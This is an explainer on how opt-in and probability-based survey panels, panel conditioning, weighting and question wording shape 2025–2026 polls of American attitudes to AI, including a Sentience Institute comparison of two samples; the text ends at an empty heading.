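# Panel Conditioning and Professional Respondents in Surveys of Public Attitudes to AI

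## What are opt-in panels, probability panels and panel conditioning?

A survey panel is a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires from time to time, usually for a small payment. Most polls about artificial intelligence rely on one, largely because surveying a fresh random sample of a whole country takes months. Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington, still does this for a reference survey. *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports 5,511 completed surveys between 30 January and 18 June. Pew sent letters with a web link, then a paper questionnaire to people who had not replied, and offered a telephone number to anyone who preferred to talk. Pew's standing panel is much faster. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, report that 5,119 people answered Pew's survey on AI in one week, from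 17 to 23 February 2026.

The two main kinds of panel differ in how people join them. To build a probability-based panel, an organisation takes a list that covers most of the population, such as postal addresses or telephone numbers, picks entries at random and tries to recruit the people it finds there. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers who come through advertisements on social media and search engines, through websites that offer rewards for surveys, or by signing themselves up, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. Nobody can state the chance that a given adult will end up in an opt-in sample, because the volunteers aren't drawn at random from a list. Many opt-in samples are also quota samples, which means the pollster admits volunteers until the counts by age, sex, region or some other trait match the census.

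Members of both kinds of panel answer mostly on the web, so a reader learns very little from the phrase "online poll". The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) makes the same point in its guidance. Most of the evidence on public attitudes to AI comes from volunteers. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) sorted 112 studies from 2014 to 2023 by sampling method. Only 18% used a probability sample, 39% used quotas or some other adjustment, and 43% used online respondents with neither.

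### Recruiting by random draw

Before 2018, Pew recruited members of its American Trends Panel by dialling random telephone numbers. Now, about once a year, it draws households at random from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter with a payment up front. Pew invites the adult with the next birthday, so that the place doesn't go to whoever in the household most likes taking surveys. It pays members $5 to $15 per survey, with the higher amounts going to groups that seldom respond. Some members take surveys by telephone, as 189 did for the AI survey.

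Of the members Pew invited in February, 87% answered. The cumulative response rate is the share of everyone originally sampled who ends up answering a given survey, including in that total the people who ignored the original letter and those who joined but later dropped out. Gottfried and colleagues put it at 3%. A low rate biases the results only to the extent that the people who didn't answer think differently about AI from those who did.

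NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, makes more effort to recruit people who do not reply. According to its *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), NORC starts in much the same way, by contacting randomly chosen households by post and telephone, and about 6% join. It then takes roughly one in five of the households that did not respond, sends them a courier package with a larger payment, and has interviewers knock on their doors, and 28% of these households join. People recruited this way tend to be more conservative than those who joined in the first round, go to church more, take less interest in the news and know less about science. Any of these traits could affect someone's view of AI, and a panel that stopped after the first round would have too few such people.

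NORC says its cumulative response rate is usually 12% to 18%, but this is not comparable with Pew's 3% because Pew's rate accounts for members lost after recruitment. NORC has left out these losses since 2025, in line with the industry standard, though it thinks the standard should include them.

Ipsos, an international polling company, recruits its KnowledgePanel from the same postal file. The panel has 60,000 members, and Ipsos gives a computing device and an internet connection to member households without internet access (Ipsos, *Panel Book*, 2026). Providing access probably matters more for surveys about AI than for most others, since people who are offline are among the least likely to have used a chatbot.

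### Recruiting volunteers

YouGov, another international polling company, runs a panel of millions that any adult can join. YouGov's *Methodology* classes it as nonprobability. Members earn points that they can exchange for small amounts of money. They cannot pick their own surveys, because YouGov decides whom to invite. It looks for a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age, education and voting behaviour. When more members are available than it needs, it also considers how recently each one has taken a survey.

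For some work YouGov goes further and uses sample matching. According to an account published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, YouGov first draws a random "target sample" of the population. For each person in it, YouGov then searches its volunteers for someone similar on a large set of traits recorded in consumer and voter databases. Only the matched volunteers answer the survey, so the method works to the extent that people who match on those traits also agree about AI.

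Prolific is a crowd-work site where researchers post paid studies for members to take. Prolific says most members hear of it through word of mouth or social media. Its "representative sample" is a quota sample. For the standard version, Prolific divides the country into 50 cells (five age brackets, five ethnic groups, two sexes), gives each cell places in proportion to the census, and fills them mainly first come, first served. If places remain empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop their age limits. Prolific says the final "sample accuracy" is then usually 95% or higher, but this measures only the share of quota requirements met, so a sample made up entirely of AI enthusiasts could score 100%.

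Marketplaces pool volunteers from many suppliers. Cint, which bought the marketplace Lucid in 2021, draws on more than 800 suppliers with over 4,600 panels between them, according to Cint's *ESOMAR 36*, its answers to a standard industry questionnaire. The researcher sets quotas and a price, and Cint promises panel owners revenue for every completed response (*The world's largest research marketplace*). The suppliers do their own recruiting, and their methods can be hard to check. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) describes a panel provider that told him it recruited "by invitation" but counted a banner advertisement on a social media site as an invitation.

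Marketplaces also route people between surveys. When someone finishes a survey or fails to qualify for it, Cint's software looks for the next best match, and it routes the average participant five times per session. Cint now does this through direct links to its suppliers, having nearly phased out the older program that the trade calls a router. Routing can distort who ends up in a poll. In Langer's example, a router sends people who drink beer to a beer survey, then sends those of the rest who chew gum to a gum survey. Everyone left goes to a political poll, which now contains no beer drinkers or gum chewers. If the first survey were instead for people who use chatbots at work, a poll on AI regulation could lack the people with the most experience of AI, and the pollster would normally have no way of knowing. Pew does not use routers for its panel.

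### Weighting and the margin of error

After collecting answers, pollsters weight them by counting some respondents more and others less, so that the sample matches known population figures for characteristics such as age, sex and education. The margin of sampling error indicates how far a result is likely to be from the one they would have got by asking everybody. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives the example of a poll in which 58% of the sample approve of a governor and the margin is three points. The true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%, and ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 times in 100.

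The margin of error calculation depends on everyone having a known chance of selection, as in a random draw. For an opt-in sample, the pollster has to estimate that chance, which OPRE (2024), a US government research office, calls "unknown (and unknowable)". This is why AAPOR says that the margin applies only to probability samples. Since 2015 its code has allowed other measures of precision for opt-in polls, as AAPOR (2016) explains, provided the pollster describes the model behind the number and how it tested the model's assumptions. The accuracy of a "plus or minus 3" on an opt-in poll therefore depends on that model. Probability panels have a milder version of the same problem. Pew knows the chance that it will pick an address, but not the chance that the person living there will agree to join.

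### How a poll can miss the public's view

Suppose a pollster asks American adults, "Should the government make companies test powerful AI systems for safety before releasing them?" The question and any numbers below without a named source are invented. If the pollster could reach everybody, 60% would say yes, 25% would say no and 15% would be unsure.

Opt-in panels can suffer from selection bias, meaning that the people who take part differ from those who do not on the thing the pollster wants to measure. Suppose a third of adults use AI every day, and 50% of them would answer yes to a poll question, compared with 65% of other adults. The true figure is then 60%. If a pollster recruits volunteers through websites and two-thirds of the sample use AI every day, the poll will show 55%. Weighting by age and sex will fix this only if the sample has too many daily users because of its mix of ages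 and sexes. YouGov concedes that weighting "cannot account for characteristics not included in weighting".

Panel conditioning is a change in people's attitudes, behaviour or reporting caused by having answered earlier surveys. It can distort results even in a panel with no selection bias. Suppose 60% of such a panel say yes when first asked the question. Some of the unsure members had never thought about safety testing, and the survey makes them notice news stories about it. By the second survey a third of them have settled on yes, and the poll shows 65%, although nobody outside the panel has changed their mind. Panel members have many opportunities to be conditioned. NORC invites the average AmeriSpeak member to two or three surveys a month, even though its selection process favours members who were not picked for the previous survey, as AP-NORC's *EPIC 2024 Project Methods and Transparency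 Report* (2024) notes. Ipsos gives new KnowledgePanel members a demographic questionnaire and a dozen more on particular topics, and asks about AI use, among other things.

Attrition, the loss of panel members over time, can look like conditioning. Suppose 600 of a panel's 1,000 members say yes to a question and 150 are unsure. If 100 of the unsure members quit and everyone else gives the same answer as before, the share saying yes rises from 60% to 67%. Researchers can check for this by looking at how the members who stayed answered the first survey. If 67% of them said yes then too, attrition accounts for the rise.

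Careless or false answers are a separate problem. A professional respondent takes a very large number of surveys, usually for the payment, but may be attentive and honest. A bogus respondent is a person or program that gives false or careless answers to collect the money. When Pew Research Center put 16 yes/no questions to several samples, an average of 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to ten or more of them, compared with 1% on probability-based panels. If 8% of the invented sample said yes to everything, measured support for testing would rise from 60% to 63%. If the question instead asked whether companies should be free to release powerful AI without testing it, which 25% of the public would favour, the same 8% would raise that figure to 31%. This tendency to agree whatever the question, which survey researchers call acquiescence, makes the public look more supportive of whatever the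 pollster proposes.

Question wording can also change the result, even when the respondents and their opinions stay the same. Adding "even if this slows American companies down" might reduce support to 48%. Removing the "not sure" option from the original question would raise support to nearly 68% if the 15% who were unsure split evenly between yes and no.

Even an accurate poll can mislead because of when it was conducted. Pew asked its AI questions in February 2026 and published the methods on 17 June. If a serious accident with an AI system in April had raised the share of people holding a particular view from 60% to 70%, the February figure would have been correct when Pew collected it but ten points too low when people read it. Timing also complicates comparisons between pollsters. The interviews in AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) took place between 23 and 27 July, five months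 after Pew's, so a gap between the two polls could be a real change in opinion.

The margin of sampling error covers none of these errors, and they can also cancel each other out. The sample with too many daily AI users gave 55%. If 8% of that sample said yes to everything, the poll would show 59%, which is almost right only because the two errors offset each other.

### Who uses which sample

Readers can't tell from the phrase "nationally representative" which kind of sample a pollster used. YouGov's *Panel Members* uses it for a panel that matches the country's demographic, geographic and socioeconomic make-up, which a panel of volunteers can do. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, uses the same phrase for its surveys in *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*. Those respondents came from Ipsos's volunteer panel, iSay, and from Dynata,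 Disqo and other suppliers, who matched them to census figures on six traits.

The pollster's name may not reveal the type of panel either. Ipsos runs both the opt-in iSay panel and the randomly recruited KnowledgePanel, and NORC sells a product that blends AmeriSpeak members with opt-in respondents. The methods statement should identify the type of sample. The *AAPOR-Required Disclosure Elements* require a pollster to state whether it used a probability sample and to describe any quotas and any screening for other surveys, such as by a router, that could have excluded people.

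| Organisation | Where the respondents come from | Kind of sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | American Trends Panel: random postal addresses (random telephone numbers before 2018) | Probability-based panel | Gottfried and colleagues |
| AP-NORC (the Associated Press and NORC) | AmeriSpeak: random households, recruited by post, email, telephone and home visits | Probability-based panel | AP-NORC |
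| YouGov | Its own panel, open to any adult | Opt-in sample, selected to resemble the population, then weighted | YouGov |
| Sentience Institute (2021 and 2023 surveys) | iSay, Dynata, Disqo and other volunteer panels | Opt-in sample, matched to the census by age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income | *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* |
| Ipsos | KnowledgePanel (random postal addresses) or iSay (volunteers) | Depends on the poll | Ipsos for KnowledgePanel |

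## How much do AI polls disagree, and how much of that comes from the questions?

American pollsters published many surveys on AI in September and October 2026, shortly after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and weeks before the midterm elections. The headline figures for public support for restraint ranged from 30% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from the questions.

### The autumn 2026 polls

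Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026). In its best-known result, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on almost the same days. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the method and main results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full split of answers.

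The other three pollsters normally rely on online volunteers. CBS News works with YouGov, which supplied the 2,064 adults for a May poll on AI (CBS News, 2026). The network's autumn results are in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026). The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, which Harvard's Center for American Political Studies runs with two Harris companies, covers registered voters, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) gives its result on AI. Navigator, a progressive polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) on 21 October.

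| Poll | Date (2026) | Pollster's usual sample | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Random telephone numbers, live interviewers | Concern that AI could threaten human survival, on four levels | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not so concerned or not at all | Quinnipiac University |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | As above | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University |
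| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Probability-based panel, web and telephone | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Opt-in sample (YouGov) | Slowing or stopping AI development | Americans want to slow it, not stop it | CBS News |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Reported 2 October | Opt-in sample of voters | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% want it | MediaPost |
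| Navigator | Published 21 October | Opt-in sample | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less | Navigator Research |

These results don't contradict each other, since the same person could worry about human survival, think AI is moving too fast, and want a bipartisan agency to regulate it. Finding real disagreement requires comparing polls with nearly the same question.

### Stopping, slowing and pausing

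Quinnipiac University and CBS News both offered stopping AI development and slowing it as separate answers. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining answers or had no opinion. CBS News also found more support for slowing than for stopping, although one of the two polls normally uses volunteers and the other does not.

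The gap is much bigger between Quinnipiac's poll and an older one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven, about twice the 30% Quinnipiac found for what sounds like the same policy.

The answer options can account for all of the difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, a person who would accept a pause but preferred a slowdown had to choose the slowdown. If everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% "stop" group would also support a pause when it was the only proposal, reaching 64% would take another 34 points from the 47% who chose "slow down", or a little over 70% of that group. That seems quite believable. If so, stopping is the first choice of roughly 30% of people, while roughly two-thirds would accept it.

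### "Not sure" and "neither"

Pew and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question about the pace of AI development, and their main results almost match. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". In September, 64% told AP-NORC "too fast". The percentages for AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone gave any other reply.

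That match is less solid than it looks. Excluding respondents who were unsure, 75% of Pew's sample said "too quickly", ten points more than in AP-NORC's poll. For the two polls to agree, nearly all of Pew's unsure respondents would have to choose "about right" or "too slow" when they have no unsure option. They may well do so, since "about right" is an easy answer for someone without a view. Alternatively, opinion could have softened between February and September, but other polls showed worry increasing over much of that time.

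The same 16% complicates a comparison with volunteers. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll in May that put "too fast" at 71%. That is seven or eight points above both probability-based panels, and a steady trend can't explain the gap because the poll was taken between the two panels' surveys. The use of volunteers may not explain it either, since 71% is within the range of 63% to 75% that Pew's own answers produce, depending on how "not sure" is counted.

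Party trust is the clearest case because the two polls are from the same week. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 42% of registered voters thought the Democratic Party would do a better job on AI and 29% the Republican Party, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference. AP-NORC's figures in Labow are 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans, with 39% saying that neither party can be trusted to do a good job. The Democrats' lead on the issue is therefore 13 points in the Quinnipiac poll and 2 points in the AP-NORC poll.

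Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, while AP-NORC reported "neither" as a full answer, and it was the most popular one. Counting only people who picked a party, the Democrats had 59% in Quinnipiac's poll and 52% in AP-NORC's, which reduces the gap in the Democratic figure from 19 points to 7. Some of the remaining gap will be chance, and some will come from comparing registered voters with all adults. The correction is rough, since people who would choose "neither" when it is offered may lean towards one party when it isn't.

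Two polls with different types of sample asked about priorities. In mid-September, *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from volunteer web panels, found that 76% prioritised safety in AI, 12% innovation, and 11% were not sure. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal. The five-point difference is about what chance alone could produce with samples of this size. Leaving out the unsure respondents raises the web-panel figure to 86%, above Quinnipiac's.

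Not every gap shrinks like this. Claims Journal reports that 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65% in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveys a probability-based panel, found 49% opposed to new data center construction in their area in 2026. The difference is at least 16 points, though neither organisation recruits volunteers. Annenberg includes "not sure" and "don't know" answers in the total in its June and July topline (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), and it surveys people online, where they can see every option. Telephone interviewers usually accept "don't know" without reading it out. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking the same people both questions.

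### Asking about regulation

Pollsters word questions about AI regulation differently, which produces different numbers even when opinion is the same. Navigator asked respondents to choose between more and less regulation. The YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens in spring used a graded scale from more regulated to less regulated. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered too little, too much or about the right amount. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said no and 13% yes. Those who said no will include people who want better enforcement of existing rules as well as people who want new ones.

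Support for particular proposals is even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In the Harris poll, 74% supported a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research had people pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33% included a new federal agency. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, and 17% trusted none of the options. Both results can be true, because many people will back an agency when asked about it alone and still prefer something else from a list. The word "bipartisan" also appeals to voters who distrust both parties.

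Mentioning slower progress in the question seems to matter less than one might expect. Quinnipiac's 86% for independent standards came with the words "even if it slows down AI development". A Gallup poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, published in September 2025, found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security under a similar condition (summarised by Public Citizen, 2026). Questions that force a choice between two sides produce similar figures. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% preferred companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred rapid advances (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025).

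Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and competition with China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This helps interpret Quinnipiac's poll, in which 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 86% supported standards that might slow development. At least 55% must therefore hold both views, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear which they would put first. Most voters in the Fox poll chose caution, but that poll took place nine months before Quinnipiac's and before the security incidents of the summer.

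### One feeling, four sets of answers

Questions about emotion best show the effect of answer options, because several pollsters used the same words in 2026. YouGov let people tick every feeling that applied. Quinnipiac had people rate their concern and their excitement separately, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) makes people say whether they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew randomizes the order of the first two answers and always puts "equally" last. Navigator uses Pew's structure with "hopeful" and "anxious".

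| Pollster | How people could answer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Rate each feeling separately | 80% concerned, 35% excited | Texas Scorecard |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | Tick all that apply | 54% cautious, 47% concerned, 38% skeptical | YouGov |
| Pew, 22–28 June | Pick one feeling, or "equally" | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally | Pew Research Center |
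| Navigator, October | Pick one feeling, or "equally" | 40% more anxious, 27% more hopeful, 26% equally | Navigator Research |

Across the polls, concern ranges from 47% to 80% and excitement from 9% to 35%. Most of the difference between Pew and Quinnipiac disappears if the people who told Pew they were "equally" concerned and excited are counted on both sides, since they presumably feel some of each. Pew's figures then become 89% with some concern and 46% with some excitement, and the gap with Quinnipiac drops from 28 points to 9 on concern and from 26 to 11 on excitement. Pew's adjusted figures are higher than Quinnipiac's on both, perhaps because some people choose "equally" when they feel very little of either.

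The choice of words matters too. Pew and Navigator used the same three-way structure, but three times as many people said they were "more hopeful" in Navigator's poll as said they were "more excited" in Pew's. It is easier to be hopeful about something than excited about it, but the two polls also had different respondents, so the whole 18-point gap can't be attributed to the adjective.

One survey can also give two impressions of the same public. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% at least somewhat agreed that AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it will make life worse, which looks mildly optimistic. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, which looks pessimistic. The last two figures add up to 121%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth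 of the sample agreed with both.

### Ipsos and Pew in 2025

The best-known disagreement between AI polls is from 2025. In an Ipsos poll, 42% of Americans said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41% said the opposite. In a Pew poll, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. People cited both results as the state of American opinion.

The Ipsos and Pew questions differed in wording and format. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* gives the Ipsos wording as "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". That statement is about things people can buy or use, while Pew asked how they feel about AI's growing use in daily life. Someone who finds a chatbot handy at work can agree with the Ipsos statement and still be worried. Ipsos also had people agree or disagree with its statement,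 a format that tends to inflate agreement. The samples may have differed too, since Ipsos normally uses online volunteers for its international AI surveys, whereas Pew used its randomly recruited panel.

Pew's middle answer explains some of the contrast with Ipsos, but it could explain all of it only under an extreme assumption. Among people who took a side, 83% were negative in Pew's poll and 49% in Ipsos's. Another 38% of Pew's respondents said they were equally excited and concerned. If all of them thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, Pew's respondents would split 48% positive to 50% negative, close to what Ipsos found. The two results are therefore not strictly incompatible.

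On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 census-matched adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, then had an AI interviewer ask them what they had in mind. Of the full sample, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Among people who talked only about AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

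Second Raven concludes that what people were picturing determined their answers, but the data don't establish this. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, and someone who has just disagreed will naturally cite job losses to explain why. A better test would randomly assign people to think about either their own lives or society before they answer.

The rerun also suggests that wording doesn't explain the whole Ipsos–Pew contrast. Second Raven used Ipsos's statement, but its results still differed from Ipsos's by 8 points on agreement and 21 on disagreement. More of its respondents took neither side (30%, against 17% for Ipsos), so the answer scales may have differed. Otherwise the difference comes from the respondents, the date or the survey method.

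### Experiments that change only the wording

Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording by randomly splitting one sample into groups and giving each group a different version of the question. Because the groups are alike on average and answer at the same time, any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, YouGov tested whether the wording of a question changed support for a pause. It asked one group only whether they supported or opposed a pause, and 58% supported it. A second group first read an argument in favour, and 61% supported it. A third read arguments on both sides, and 60% supported it. YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference, at least among the versions it tried.

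The result is reassuring, but wording can change answers much more than that. YouGov ran a similar three-way test in Britain on whether to leave the European Convention on Human Rights. When the statement said Britain should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out", 38% agreed and 41% disagreed. When it said Britain should stay to protect people's rights, 61% agreed and 21% disagreed. When asked a neutral question, 20% were for leaving and 48% for staying. Opponents of leaving had a lead 37 points larger with the second slanted statement than with the first.

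The difference in design probably matters. In the AI test, people read an argument and then answered a plain question about support. In the human rights test, the argument was part of the statement, so a person who liked border control had to reject the argument to disagree. YouGov also expected wording to matter less where opinion is more settled. About a quarter of Britons usually say they don't know whether to leave the convention, compared with one in six on sending fighter jets to Ukraine. On the pace of AI, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, close to the Ukraine figure. Opinion on narrower matters, such as which agency should test AI models, is likely to be less settled.

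A second British test measured the effect of the agree/disagree format alone. When people judged a statement that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% to 24% agreed. When they chose between too little, too much and about the right amount, 17% said too little. If the Ipsos question had the same five-to-seven-point bias, the 42% who agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks would fall to about 36%, slightly closer to Pew's result. Careless respondents who agree with everything would also inflate the Ipsos figure.

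Pollsters rarely publish tests like this on AI regulation, and the nearest substitutes are weaker. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, had voters choose between mandatory safety standards and a changing set of alternatives. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the standards won every time, which is decent evidence that support doesn't depend on one unpopular alternative. But the questions, printed in its *AI Toplines* (2026), presented arguments that the institute itself had written before people chose.

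Concrete detail can also shift opinion in the other direction. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), respondents were wary of military AI in the abstract, but when the pollster described the US military using AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more supported this than opposed it. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that small changes in a question's terms or time span can produce very different answers.

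### Why a gap between polls cannot isolate the sample

Suppose a volunteer poll puts support for an AI policy eight points higher than a probability-based panel does. The difference could come from the kind of people who volunteer, other polling errors, the presence of an interviewer, or surveying voters instead of all adults. The eight-point difference alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

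The comparisons above suggest how large the effects of other causes can be. Quinnipiac and Annenberg differed by at least 16 points on data centers, though neither used volunteer respondents. Counting "neither" as a proper answer was associated with a 12-point change in the gap between two polls on party trust. An eight-point effect from volunteering, in either direction, could easily go unnoticed among differences of that size. Agreement between polls doesn't prove they are accurate either, as the near-identical Pew and AP-NORC figures on pace show.

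Collecting more polls doesn't necessarily separate the effect of sample type from the effect of question wording, because each pollster tends to keep its own sample type and style of question. Advocacy groups, for example, often buy opt-in samples, which are cheap, and write questions with their own policies in mind. An average of opt-in polls on AI regulation may therefore contain more slanted questions than an average of probability polls, and the resulting difference would look like an effect of sample type. Giving the same questionnaire to both kinds of sample at about the same time separates the two effects.

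### Findings that hold across sample types

Some conclusions hold despite all of these differences. Majorities said AI was moving too fast on two probability-based panels (63% and 64%) and in YouGov's opt-in sample (71%). Only small minorities want to go faster. On the probability-based panels, 2% and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In the opt-in samples, 12% of Navigator's respondents wanted less regulation and 12% of those in *Trump and AI* put innovation first. In Quinnipiac's poll, 9% opposed independent safety standards. The share favoring speed rises to about 20% only when pollsters make respondents choose between caution and speed.

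Worry also outweighs enthusiasm in nearly every question format, whether pollsters measure concern, anxiety or pessimism. In the May YouGov poll that Tech Newsday describes, 51% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic. The main exceptions are the Ipsos question and questions on whether AI improves life for the average person. Both are about how useful AI is, and many worried people consider it useful.

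Three polls also found majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in favour of restraint on AI, but the gap between the parties ranged from 5 to 22 points. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Navigator found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured more regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that, among 5,154 online volunteers, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

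## Do opt-in respondents hold different views on AI from the general public?

The best evidence comes from the few studies that asked two samples the same questions about AI. The most detailed is by the Sentience Institute, which runs a recurring US survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In November and December 2024, it gave the survey to 1,099 adults from Ipsos and partner panels and to 1,510 adults recruited through Prolific's "representative sample" option.

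*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports statistically significant differences between the Prolific and Ipsos samples on 82% of survey items, even after the institute weighted both to census figures. Prolific users saw less risk in AI and showed less moral concern for it. Among them, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI (AI with feelings or experiences), compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

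Statistical significance means only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With samples this large, a gap of about four percentage points is enough, so the groups could differ significantly on 82% of items without being far apart on many of them. The gap on the ban is about twice that size, but majorities of both samples favoured it.

Neither sample is random. The institute calls the Ipsos sample nationally representative, but the Ipsos respondents are volunteers too. The comparison therefore measures how much two opt-in samples differ, and can't show by itself which one is closer to the public.

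### Measured traits explain little of the gap

Prolific users differed clearly from the Ipsos sample. About 51% of them had a university degree, against 39% of the Ipsos sample, and fewer than 1% had left school without a diploma, against 10%. They were more liberal and less religious. They also had far more experience with AI, with 64% having had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

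The institute tested whether these differences account for the gap in attitudes. It used regressions, which estimate how much an outcome changes with a given trait. With only the choice of sample as a predictor, Prolific users scored 0.30 points lower on perceived threat from AI, with a likely range of 0.16 to 0.44. This difference is small. Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen Prolific user would see less threat than a randomly chosen person from the other sample only about 55 times in 100. For moral concern, the figure would be about 62 in 100. The institute then added traits such as age, sex, exposure to AI and owning a robotic device, and the choice of sample still predicted people's answers.

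The next step was an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two group averages into a part that the groups' make-up predicts and a part that it doesn't. In an invented example, one sample has 20 percentage points more people who work with AI, and such people score one point lower on perceived threat. The samples' make-up then predicts a gap of 0.2 points. If the real gap is 0.25, this trait explains 80% of it and leaves 20% unexplained.

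The institute's own results were very different. "AI moral concern" and the other index names in the table are shortened from the institute's labels, and all averages are unweighted.

| Index | Ipsos average | Prolific average | Share of gap that measured traits explain | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of minds in AI | 45.61 | 40.62 | −44% | 144% |
| AI moral concern | 2.94 | 2.51 | 4% | 96% |
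| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | −120% | 220% |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 8% | 92% |
| Activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | −111% | 211% |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | −40% | 140% |

A negative share means that the measured traits predict a difference in the opposite direction from the one observed. Based on their age, income, politics, contact with AI and other measured traits, Prolific users should have scored about 0.10 points higher than the Ipsos sample on perceived threat. They scored 0.25 points lower, which leaves 0.35 points, or 140% of the gap, to be explained by something the institute didn't measure.

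Two kinds of familiarity with AI had opposite associations with perceived threat. Prolific users read and watched more about AI, which was associated with seeing less threat and accounted for 39% of the gap. They also had more direct experiences, on a list ranging from chatting with an AI to reading a book on AI ethics. These were associated with seeing more threat and contributed −60% to the gap. The institute concludes that a researcher could not get Ipsos-like results by adjusting for AI exposure or by admitting only Prolific users with little of it.

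The institute weighted the two samples differently, which weakens the comparison. It weighted the Ipsos sample on six traits, including education and income, but the Prolific sample only on age, sex and ethnicity, to match how each supplier recruits. The 57% for Prolific therefore comes from a sample that still has too many graduates. Identical weighting might have reduced the 82%, though the decomposition gives little reason to expect a big change.

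### Which sample was closer to the public?

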